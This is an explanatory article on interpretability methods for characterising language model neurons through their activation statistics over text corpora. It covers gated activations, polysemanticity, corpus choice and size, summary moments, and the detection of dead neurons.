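# Characterising language model neurons by their activation statistics over text datasets

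## What a neuron's activations are and what they can show

A language model predicts the next piece of a text by passing numbers through a stack of layers. A neuron now usually means one hidden unit in one of those layers. It takes in many numbers and outputs one, called its activation, which changes with the text. A neuron might output a large number on the names of months and almost nothing elsewhere, though most neurons have less clear patterns. To characterise a neuron, researchers run a large body of text (a corpus) through the model, record the activation at every position, and look for what the positions with high activations have in common. This method is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and requires only the model's weights and some text.

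### From text to one number

Before the model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Activations are therefore recorded per token. A high activation on "appiness" may well be a response to the whole word, since the model processes text from left to right and the word is complete only at its last fragment.

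The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn adds to this vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

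Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the feed-forward layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the residual stream at one position after rescaling, W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights, the b terms are learned constants, and σ is a simple function that the layer applies to each number separately. Neuron j has one row of W_in and one column of W_out. The layer multiplies this row by x entry by entry and sums the results, which gives a large number when x points in much the same direction as the row. Adding the neuron's constant and applying σ gives its activation. The layer then scales the neuron's column of W_out by that activation, and the model adds the result to the residual stream, which is the neuron's only effect.

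A record of a neuron's activations gives direct evidence about what makes the neuron activate, but not about what its output then does. There are also many neurons to study. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304, and *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) reports that feed-forward layers contain two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

### Why look at single neurons

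An analyst need not study neurons one at a time, since any direction in the space of a layer's activation vector could carry meaning. The case for studying single neurons rests on the activation function σ. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the argument by changing the coordinates. If the model handles a vector only with matrices, as it does a word embedding, one can multiply the vector by an invertible matrix M and the weights that come next by the inverse of M. The model then computes exactly what it did before, although every coordinate now means something different, so the original coordinates were arbitrary.

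Rotating a layer's activations before an elementwise function and rotating them back afterwards can change the result. For example, ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1). The function therefore treats the layer's own coordinates differently from other directions, which creates some pressure during training for meaningful properties to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call these coordinates a privileged basis, but stress that properties often fail to line up with it.

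Gurnee and colleagues tested how much the neuron coordinates matter. Using five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, they correlated each neuron's activations over 100 million tokens with those of every neuron in the other models. They then repeated the comparison after randomly rotating the other models' activations. For 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model, the best match among real neurons beat the best match among rotated ones by more than 0.5 on average. The coordinate axis is clearly not arbitrary for those neurons. The test gives no such evidence for the great majority, although a neuron could mean something in one model without having a close match in another.

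Single coordinates of the residual stream may be informative, although they lack the architectural reason that neurons have. The layers read and write the stream through matrices, so by the same argument a single coordinate should mean nothing. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model and found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer. They ruled out the rescaling step and rounding error as causes. Models that they trained with a randomly rotated residual stream performed just as well and showed no special coordinates there. They tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts each stored weight separately. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that the signs of single residual coordinates carry readable information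 about concepts, and gives a similar but purely correlational result for feed-forward activations.

### Sign, and the meaning of "active"

With ReLU, an activation is either zero or positive, so a neuron is active when its activation is above zero. GPT-2 instead uses GELU, σ(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU follows ReLU closely but dips below zero for negative inputs, to a minimum of about −0.17. The above-zero rule still works tolerably well for GELU.

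Many newer open models use gated neurons, for which it does not. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with a gated unit called SwiGLU. Such a neuron reads the residual stream twice, through a gate vector and a linear input vector, and multiplies the results:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

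Swish has nearly the same shape as GELU, but the second factor can take any size and either sign. The activation can therefore be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in layer 30 of the open model OLMo-7B that promotes "when" as the next token as its activation goes far below zero, for example at the end of "puts you on multiple webpages at". An analyst who read only the highest activations would instead see cases where the neuron suppresses "when".

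The sign of an activation has no meaning in itself, because flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out reverses every activation but leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. Which sign holds the readable pattern is an accident of training, so both ends of the activation range are worth examining. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each gated neuron as two units, one per sign.

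"Active" then needs a stated rule, and published rules differ. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) counts a gated neuron as activated when the gate factor exceeds zero, whatever the linear factor does. Gurnee and colleagues, working with ungated models, counted activations above zero. Applied to the same gated neuron, the two rules disagree half the time in this worked example:

| w_gate · x | w_in · x | Activation | Active if activation > 0 | Active if gate factor > 0 |
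|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | yes | yes |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | no | yes |
| −1 | −3 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| −1 | 3 | −0.8 | no | no |

An activation of −11.8 changes the residual stream as much as one of +11.8, but the above-zero rule counts it as inactive. Shabalin and Piotrowski avoid this by splitting activations by sign and keeping only the largest in each layer, about 50 per token. This discards small values, which is usually harmless but may not always be. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron whose weakly negative gate factor helps to reinforce "again" after the token "once". Because these rules differ, an activation frequency, the share of tokens on which a neuron is active, is hard to interpret unless the rule used is stated.

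### Neurons that respond to several things

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, responds to markers of time, to negation and to programming tokens for graphical interfaces. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) derives these groups from the neuron's weights and then checks them against its activations. For each group, a second language model wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 neutral ones. In the cases shown, the fitting sentences consistently produced higher peak activations. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic, as opposed to a monosemantic neuron, which responds to one.

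The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over several neurons. A toy model by Elhage and colleagues demonstrates this with a network that has to store five properties in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the properties are present most of the time, the network stores only the two most important. When each is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

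Suppose one arrow lies along the first axis. The first coordinate is then 1 when that arrow's property is present, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the remaining two. If we treat this coordinate as a neuron, it is positive for three unrelated properties. This is only an analogy, because the toy's two dimensions have no σ of their own. The network can tolerate this overlap because the properties are rare. If they occur independently, then when one is present, the other four are all absent about two times in three.

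Superposition and polysemanticity are different, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also notes. Two neurons can represent two properties without superposition, but if the properties' directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that the layer represents more properties than it has neurons.

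The main alternative to the neuron as a unit of analysis is the feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These features usually score higher than neurons on interpretability, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that many may be illusory or play no causal part in the model.

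Recent evidence is somewhat more favourable to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared them with the features of transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but approximate a whole feed-forward layer. In late layers, features that nearly duplicate a single neuron made up over half of all transcoder activity. On a test of how coherent a unit's examples are, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the very top of the activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. Neurons were also much worse at picking out specific phrases. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature that best predicted the phrase had it in its top example 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. A neuron seems a defensible unit mainly in later layers and at high activations, and a reader who looks only at high activations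 will overrate it.

### Three claims about one neuron

Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron for "blue". Its activation is large whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing the activation by hand shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. These are three separate claims, and it is easy to establish one and write as if all three were true.

A neuron responds to X if its activations are higher on X than on other text. Recall, the share of X's occurrences that activate the neuron, measures how reliably it does so. Whether it responds only to X also depends on the rest of the corpus, and is measured by precision, the share of the neuron's activations that fall on X. When X is rare, recall can be high while precision is low. For example, suppose a neuron is active on 90% of French tokens and 2% of all others, in a corpus of a million tokens of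 which 1% are French. It activates 9,000 times on French and 19,800 times on other text, so its precision is 31%. "French neuron" would fairly describe what it responds to, but would not reliably predict where it activates next, because most of its activations are on other text.

Recorded activations, however many, cannot establish whether the model uses the neuron for X, because that depends on the neuron's effects. Another OLMo neuron in the study by Gerstner and Schütze activates where "today" or "nowadays" would be a plausible next word, but it promotes "these", apparently because "these days" would fit. An analyst who saw only its activations might label it a neuron for the present time and miss what it contributes. Gerstner and Schütze chose their cases for clarity, all from the last layers, and offer their readings as possible ones. Establishing whether the model uses a neuron for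 X requires an intervention such as ablation, which fixes the activation at zero or at its average to see what changes in the output.

### Where the procedure comes from

Researchers were interpreting individual neurons well before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to Hinton (1986), where units of a small network came to encode recognisable properties. Karpathy and colleagues (2015) and Li and colleagues (2016) inspected units by hand in recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and carry a state vector from each word to the next. They found units that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets and negation. Others reported units that tracked sentence length, and Radford and colleagues (2017) reported one that tracked sentiment.

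Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) made the search systematic in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* Their neurons were dimensions of the state vector in recurrent translation and language models, so they differ from feed-forward units. The team labelled the words of 20,000 sentences with grammatical and semantic tags, recorded the state at each word, fitted a linear classifier to predict the tag, and ranked the neurons by their classifier weights. For some neurons, they also listed the ten words with the highest activations. Neuron 1925 came out as a month neuron, with months as nine of its ten words and "presidential" as the other. Neuron 1902 was strongly positive on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative on past-tense verbs, so the need to examine both positive and negative activations predates gated units.

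Their figures also give reason for caution. The classifier for English parts of speech in the translation model reached 93.5% accuracy, but giving each word its most frequent tag reached 91.6%. The classifier scored 89.1% when retrained on only the top-ranked tenth of neurons, and still scored 80.6% when retrained on only the bottom-ranked tenth. Traces of grammar were nearly everywhere in the model, so being able to predict a property from some neurons is poor evidence that they specialise in it. The neurons that ranked highest for grammar were also not the ones whose removal hurt translation most.

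Geva and colleagues brought the practice to transformer feed-forward layers in 2021, by reading the passages on which a neuron's activation is highest. Analysts now tend to start by choosing the text, running it through the model, recording the activations and computing summary statistics for each neuron. They then read the top-activating examples to form a hypothesis, and test it against text labelled for the property in question. Next they write a description of the neuron and check whether it predicts activations on text they did not use to form it. Finally, they intervene on the neuron to see whether it affects the output as expected. In practice they go back and forth between these steps, but the choice of text is hard to change later. A full record for the medium-sized GPT-2 over 100 million tokens would contain nearly ten trillion numbers, so it is more practical to keep only the counts,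 averages and extreme cases. Changing the corpus then means running the model again.

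## Choosing the text: source, size and composition

What a neuron appears to respond to depends heavily on the text an analyst runs through the model. For example, neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, looked like a detector for one phrase when tested on a narrow set of passages. Across 300 million tokens of varied text, it activated on many unrelated phrases, and across 10 billion tokens, its highest activations were mostly on German words.

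In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that detect compound words such as "prime factors", which mean something different from their two words taken separately. They chose 21 of these pairs and collected 24-token passages from the Pile, the large mixed corpus on which EleutherAI trained Pythia. For each pair, they aimed for 2,000 passages ending in the pair and 8,000 ending in one of its words next to a different word. They found many neurons for every pair that separated the two kinds of passage almost perfectly.

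Every near miss in this test shares a word with the compound, so a neuron can pass and still respond to thousands of other phrases. In a wider range of text, 300 million tokens from the Pile's test portion, neuron 111 (70M.L1.N111) activated on "factors" after "prime", but also on the fragment "Coven" after "International" and on many other word pairs. In 16 of its top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens of the training portion, it activated on the "he" of German words that begin "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). An analyst might have called it a "prime factors" neuron after the first test and a German neuron after the last, but neither label would have covered most of its behaviour.

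The two large runs differ both in size and in whether the model had trained on the text, so size may not be the whole explanation, though it could be enough. A random 3% of the larger corpus would contain an average of about 0.5 passages from those 16 German ones, and would contain none of them about 62% of the time.

### How much text is enough

Many published records are much smaller than this. For *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded activations of OLMo-7B on slightly more than 20 million tokens. Neuronpedia, a website with pages on the internal units of many models, lists 32,768 passages of 128 tokens (about 4.2 million tokens) as the basis for one sparse autoencoder feature.

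These sizes are large enough for studying common behaviour. A neuron that is active on 1% of tokens activates about 200,000 times in 20 million tokens, which is enough to estimate an average. But they can be too small for rare patterns, such as the table's example of one that occurs once per 100 million tokens. The table also gives the highest activation frequency that is still plausible for a neuron that never activates in the sample.

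| Tokens | Expected occurrences of the pattern | Chance of seeing none | 95% upper bound if the neuron never activates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million | 0.04 | 96% | 7 in 10 million |
| 20 million | 0.2 | 82% | 1.5 in 10 million |
| 300 million | 3 | 5% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 billion | 100 | almost zero | 3 in 10 billion |

The calculation for the last column assumes that tokens are independent. If a neuron is active on a share p of tokens, the chance that it never activates in N tokens is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so the upper bound on p is about 3/N. A neuron at a bound of 1.5 in 10 million would still activate 150,000 times over a trillion tokens, so it is risky to call a neuron dead because it did not activate on a small corpus.

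Tokens are not independent, however. They come in documents, and a document in Finnish contains hundreds of Finnish tokens while most documents contain none. The GLUScope corpus has 45,734 texts, with an average length of about 437 tokens. Survey statisticians deal with this kind of clustering by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of tokens per text and ρ is the correlation between activations on two tokens from the same text. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is about 45, and the bound rises from 1.5 to about 67 in 10 million. In the worst case each text counts as a single observation, and the corpus can only rule out kinds of document more common than about one in 15,000. An analyst can't estimate ρ from a neuron that never activated and would have to borrow a value from other neurons. For a fixed number of tokens, many short passages from different documents give a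 tighter bound than a few long ones.

A larger corpus also doesn't make a list of top examples more representative. The top 20 activations are about one in every 15 million in a corpus of 300 million tokens, and one in every 500 million in a corpus of 10 billion. As the corpus grows, a list of fixed length covers a more extreme part of the range, which is probably why German words displaced all other examples for neuron 111. The extra text is most useful if the analyst also keeps counts, or a random sample of weaker activations.

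### The model's training data or other text

Even a large corpus won't reveal a neuron's response to something the corpus doesn't contain. The model's own training data is the obvious first choice, because the model learned from it what its neurons respond to. A random sample of that data also has the same mix of text as the whole, so activation frequencies measured on it should be close to those at the end of training. Gerstner and Schütze recommend OLMo models for this kind of work because the models' developers have published the training corpus, Dolma. Most developers of open-weight models have not published theirs.

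The drawback of using training text is that the model may have memorised some passages, so a neuron may respond to a particular string when the analyst thinks it responds to a general property. Held-out text from the same source avoids most of this problem, although it can still contain duplicates of training passages. Gurnee and colleagues took many of their datasets from the Pile's test set, but it is much smaller than the training set, so they had to use the training set for their 10 billion tokens.

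Other text makes sense when the analyst wants to know how the neuron behaves in use. This matters most for chat-tuned models, which developers train first on web text and then on conversations. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model. To bring out a wide range of behaviour, they combined all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, with 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a web corpus.

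The chat logs seem to have helped describe one of their neurons, number 8883 in layer 31. Its best description lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", together with the Cyrillic "НАБ". The examples behind the description include one in Russian and one in Italian, both of which read like chatbot replies. The Russian example suggests that the neuron responds to something like a sound or a spelling that crosses alphabets. An analyst with only English web pages would probably have concluded that it responds to a sequence of Latin letters.

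### What the common corpora leave out

Geva et al. (2021) used WikiText-103 to study a model trained on the same corpus, so the text matched the model's training data exactly. For a current model that also handles code, chat and dozens of languages, WikiText-103 would cover only a small part of the text it processes.

| Corpus | What it contains | What is mostly missing |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | About 100 million tokens of English Wikipedia articles that editors rated as good or featured | Code, conversation, informal writing, other languages |
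| The Pile | Web pages, scientific papers, patents, court opinions, code, email and other sources, up to 2020 | Chatbot conversations, most other languages, recent events |
| Dolma | Mainly English web pages, with code, papers and books | Chatbot conversations, most other languages |
| FineWeb | Trillions of tokens of English web pages | Code, other languages, labels for the type of text |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | One million conversations from 2023 between the public and 25 chatbots, in many languages | Long documents, replies from newer models |

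A neuron can look meaningless if the dataset lacks the text it responds to. Neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia-1B, which Gurnee and colleagues also examined, activates on the keyword "return" in the programming language Go but not in other programming languages. WikiText-103 contains almost no Go code. An analyst using it would have to rely on whatever weak activations the neuron showed on encyclopaedia articles, and might well find a pattern in them.

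A corpus can also contain the property of interest but vary too little in other ways. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to particular languages using Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. Its subjects and style are similar throughout, and they acknowledged that their classifiers might be picking up on these rather than the language itself. A French neuron found this way may respond only to French parliamentary speech, which could be checked by testing it on other French text, such as recipes.

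Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) also combined chat logs with web text in *NeuronScope*, using LMSYS-Chat-1M and FineWeb to count the distinct meanings of neurons in three models. They found about five per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and a little over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They note that their method may be sensitive to the quality and diversity of the text. Qwen3 models learned from text in more than a hundred languages, but FineWeb is limited to English, so nearly all the text in other languages would have to come from the chat logs. The count for Qwen3-4B could therefore be too low, and all three counts depend on the corpus.

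An analyst who mixes sources must decide how much of each to include. Suppose chat makes up 1% of the tokens, and a neuron responds equally often and equally strongly to chat and web text. Its top 20 examples would then include any chat only about 18% of the time. Choi and colleagues balanced the sources when they divided their corpus into three equal parts, one for finding examples and two for later testing. Analysts can instead keep a separate list of top examples for each source, which takes little extra work and avoids having to choose the right mixture in advance.

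### Natural text or constructed phrases

Some researchers have used constructed input instead of a corpus. They feed the model short word sequences (n-grams), sometimes repeating a phrase until it fills a sentence, and look for a common theme in the sequences that activate the neuron most. This lets them control exactly which words appear and how often, so they can test rare phrases as easily as common ones.

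The neuron may respond to how the sequences were constructed. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, following an earlier survey, that these sequences are often ungrammatical and that a high activation may be a response to something like repetition. If every test input repeats its phrase eight times, a neuron that detects repeated text will activate on all of them, and small differences between phrases will determine which theme the analyst reports.

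Their own experiment shows how far artificial input can push an activation. They took 924 neurons in BERT, an older Google model, and adjusted an input vector step by step to raise each neuron's activation, without requiring the vector to correspond to any word. Their neurons are coordinates of a layer's output, not hidden units. The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best single word in the vocabulary. They were also not close to any word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the nearest one, while unrelated-looking pairs such as "sofa" and "unit" reach 0.15.

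Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words capture only about 3% of what a neuron can do, and that explanations based on words are therefore doubtful. That conclusion seems too strong, because BERT never receives the constructed vectors in normal use. An activation of 42.5 shows what the neuron could output, not what it does on text. They also compared the vectors only with single words, and sentences might produce higher activations. The result is still a good reason not to rank natural and constructed inputs in the same list, since strange input can produce very large activations unrelated to the neuron's ordinary behaviour.

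Constructed text is more useful once natural text has suggested a hypothesis. An analyst can then write grammatical sentences that differ in one word and see whether the activation changes. The compound-word passages for Pythia were a compromise, because the sentences were real but the researchers selected them by their last two words. Neuron 111 shows that real sentences can still mislead if the selection is narrow.

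### Cutting and marking the passages

A neuron's activation at a token depends on all the preceding text in the passage, so cutting a document into excerpts removes context. Choi and colleagues used web excerpts of 65 tokens, in which a token has on average only 32 tokens before it. Excerpts this short would rarely reveal that a neuron tracks whether a long quotation is still open. Their chat passages were equally short and always came from the start of a conversation, so a long first message would leave no room for the chatbot's reply.

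Gerstner and Schütze cut documents off after 1,024 tokens, so the later parts of long documents never appear. Neuroscope, an earlier website of top-activating examples, had a limit twice that. Document openings are unusual text, full of titles, dates and licence notices, so Gurnee and colleagues took random stretches from the Europarl documents and ignored the first 50 tokens of code files when averaging activations. If passages must be short, it helps to run 128 tokens through the model and record only the last 64, so that every recorded token has at least 64 others before it.

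The first position needs separate treatment because in many transformers it carries unusually large internal values, whichever token is there. If the passage starts directly with text, its first token may reach the list of top examples for this reason alone. Analysts usually put a beginning-of-sequence marker there and leave it out of the statistics. Gerstner and Schütze used the end-of-text marker from OLMo's tokenizer for this purpose. They note that TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, adds such a marker by default while the standard Hugging Face library does not, so two people could run the same model on the same text and get different records.

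Chat models add further markers that show where a turn begins and who is speaking. Choi and colleagues placed the same opening, which includes a system message with two dates, before every web excerpt, so that the model processed it as a message from a user. This puts both sources in the same format, so a difference between them is less likely to come from the markers. But the opening makes up 30 of the 95 tokens in each passage, and because the model processes text from left to right, a neuron has the same activations on those tokens every time. If it is active on just one of them, its activation frequency is at least 1.05%, whatever the rest of the text contains. If its highest activation falls in the opening, all passages tie and the list of top examples is arbitrary.

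Discarding the markers altogether would be a mistake, because some neurons may really be responding to the structure of a conversation. Choi and colleagues found 109 neurons with at least one candidate description that mentioned a special token. Recording the marker positions separately keeps this information without distorting the other statistics.

Duplicates are also a problem, because a web page that appears 20 times in a corpus can fill a list of 20 examples by itself. Gerstner and Schütze allow each text only once per list, which stops a text with several high activations from appearing repeatedly but does not exclude copies of it under different entries. In a dataset about people, Gurnee and colleagues limited each name to three occurrences so that a few famous individuals would not dominate. It seems sensible to remove near-copies before choosing examples, but to keep them when estimating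 how often a neuron was active in training, since the model was trained on them too.

Finally, each passage should have a source label, a document identifier and its position in the document. These take up almost no space, and without them nobody can check whether 16 striking examples come from 16 documents or from one. Labels also let the analyst split results by source, which is important because a neuron's top examples can share one theme in one corpus and an unrelated theme in another, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found for BERT in 2021. Gurnee and colleagues suggest testing whether a French neuron responds to anything else by reading its top examples from sources where little French should occur. Rare responses that would never reach the overall list are much more likely to appear there.

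| Aim | Text | Size | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a neuron when the training data is public | Random sample of the training data, preferably a portion kept out of training | 20 million tokens for averages, 300 million or more for rare patterns | Long passages, a marker in first position, near-copies removed from example lists |
| Describe a neuron when the training data is not public | Web text plus code and the model's main other languages | As above, for each source | Separate example lists for each source |
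| Study a chat-tuned model | Chat logs and web text | As above, for each source | The model's own chat format, with its markers recorded separately; later turns as well as first messages |
| Compare several models | The same text for all of them | Equal for all models | Cut at the same characters, because tokenizers differ |
| Claim that a neuron never activates, or responds to one thing only | The widest mixture available, including sources where the property should be absent | At least 3/f tokens to detect a frequency of f, and more if the response clusters in documents | Document identifiers, so that the number of independent texts is known |
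| Test a specific hypothesis | Grammatical sentences that differ in one respect | Dozens to hundreds of sentences | Only after natural text has suggested the hypothesis |

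## Summary statistics and automatic tests that sort neurons into kinds

An analyst can run the chosen corpus through the model once and record a few summary statistics for each neuron. Simple rules applied to these statistics can identify neurons that never activate, that respond to a single word, or that respond to a position in the text. The statistics are a weaker guide to meaning, since they can be identical for two neurons that respond to very different text.

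### What to record for each neuron

Six quantities cover most purposes, starting with activation frequency. The mean μ and the variance σ² give the typical activation and the spread around it. Skew and kurtosis describe the shape of the distribution, where v is the activation at one token:

skew = average of ((v − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((v − μ)/σ)⁴

Skew is positive when the extreme values lie mostly above the mean. Kurtosis is high when a few extreme values account for much of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, but some sources, including *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, subtract 3 so that a normal distribution has a value of 0. This section uses kurtosis without that subtraction.

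The sixth quantity is the neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary. It is the easiest to read, because sorting the tokens by this average shows at once whether a few stand out. It helps to leave out tokens that occur only a handful of times, since their averages are mostly noise.

The program can compute all of this without storing the activations. It keeps a count and running sums of v, v², v³ and v⁴, preferably in high precision because the final formulas subtract large numbers that nearly cancel. The vocabulary averages take more space because there is one for each pair of neuron and token. For GPT-2 Medium, that is 98,304 × 50,257 averages, or about 20 gigabytes.

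If a neuron outputs 1 on a share p of tokens and 0 on the rest, its skew and kurtosis depend only on p, not on which tokens activate it. Its kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which gives 1 for a neuron active on half of tokens, 98 for one active on 1% and 998 for one active on 0.1%. A neuron that responds to one property found on 1% of tokens therefore has a kurtosis of 98, and so does a neuron that responds to ten unrelated properties found on 0.1% each.

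The activation function can also produce high kurtosis by itself. Suppose a ReLU's input (the pre-activation) is normally distributed, with a mean two standard deviations below zero. The input's kurtosis is 3. After the ReLU, about 98% of the values are zero and the kurtosis is about 190, although the neuron has not become more selective. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this in their study of five GPT-2 models by computing the mean, skew and kurtosis of pre-activations.

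Gated neurons have two pre-activations, and multiplying them raises kurtosis further. The product of two independent normal variables with mean zero has a kurtosis of 9, or 18 if one of them passes through a ReLU first, which is roughly what a gated neuron does. So it makes sense to compute the moments of each pre-activation separately rather than compare the output's kurtosis with the normal distribution's 3.

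### Deciding when a neuron is active

Counting a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero suits ReLU and works acceptably for GELU. For GELU, though, this rule counts an activation of 0.01 the same as a large one, so it helps to also report how often the neuron exceeds a higher threshold.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted a GELU or Swish neuron as dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 throughout a dataset. For OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU, they required exact zeros. They examined the first, middle and last layers of several models on question-answering, toxicity and film-review data. In the first layer, they found 23.4% of neurons dead in OPT-6.7B and 21.5% in Phi-2, which uses GELU, but at most 0.05% in the gated models Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen 2.5.

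The band may have caused much of this apparently large difference between architectures. Swish is below −0.1 for all inputs between about −3.5 and −0.23. Singh and Sajjad measured the output of the activation function, so a gate whose input always fell in that range would never open but would still count as alive. GELU has the same problem over a narrower range, from about −1.5 to −0.25, so the figure for Phi-2 is probably an undercount. Storing the weights in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16 hardly changed the counts, so an analyst short of memory can probably measure dead neurons on a compressed model.

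A threshold for gated neurons should treat both signs alike and account for the usual size of activations in the layer. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) propose such a rule in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. At each token, they keep the fewest neurons whose absolute activations add up to at least a fraction p of the layer's total absolute activation. For example, if a layer's five neurons have activations of −11.8, 3, 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1, the absolute values add up to 16, so with p = 0.9 the kept neurons must reach at least 14.4. The two largest add up to 14.8, so only those two count as active.

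Szatkowski and colleagues wanted to make models faster, so they looked for the largest share of activations they could set to zero while the model kept 99% of its performance. With p chosen this way, "inactive" means that the model can do without the activation, but the share it could do without varied a lot between tasks. The rule also makes a neuron's status depend on other neurons' activations, so an activation of the same size can count as active on one token and inactive on the next. For describing single neurons, it is probably simpler to set one threshold per layer, such as a multiple of the layer's median absolute activation, and to report separate frequencies for positive and negative activations.

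### Dead neurons

In the largest study of activation frequency, *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Almost all their measurements depend only on whether an activation is zero, which is the simplest threshold. They loaded one layer at a time so that they could run even the largest model on a single graphics processor.

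The search for dead neurons used over 20 million tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics exercises, programming forums, Reddit, code, European Parliament proceedings, court opinions and medical abstracts. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of neurons never activated. Nearly all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also activated least often. Larger models had more dead neurons.

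Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly process words and short phrases, which are few enough that many can have their own neurons in a large model, while the finer shades of meaning in later layers are too numerous for this. The 350M model doesn't fit the trend, as it has no dead neurons. It is also the only model in the family that applies its rescaling step after each block instead of before, so this small design choice may matter more here than size.

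A dead neuron in this sense may be unable to activate on any text, or it may respond to something so rare that it never appeared in the dataset. Voita and colleagues leave both possibilities open, but argue that rare patterns would further support their view that early neurons are specialised. That is true, but neurons that can't activate at all represent nothing, so they would not be evidence of specialisation.

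A larger corpus can give stronger evidence that a neuron is dead but cannot prove it, as the 3/N bound shows. Shorter windows give much higher counts of dead neurons. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) counts a neuron as dead for a training step if it never activates on that step's tokens, which number about a million. With the recommended setting for encouraging zero activations, over 30% of neurons were dead by this rule. A neuron that activates once every 5 million tokens would look dead in 82% of such steps, but in only 2% of samples of 20 million tokens.

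A neuron's weights are sometimes enough to prove that it can never activate. When the model rescales the residual stream before the feed-forward layer, the layer's input x has a length of at most √d, where d is its number of coordinates (with any learned scale and shift folded into the neuron's weights and constant). The pre-activation is therefore at most √d times the length of the neuron's input weight vector, plus its constant. If this sum is negative, no text can activate a ReLU neuron. The test will miss many neurons that are dead in practice, because real text produces only some of the vectors this bound allows.

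In *Aurora*, a study of the training algorithm Muon, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) counted dead neurons in gated models. They counted a neuron as dead if its average activation size (root mean square) was below 5% of the layer's median and it would also have received almost none of the training update. In Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons met both conditions, nearly all of them in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer did. They repeated the count on two web datasets, a code dataset and a mathematics dataset, and over 99% of the dead neurons were the same each time.

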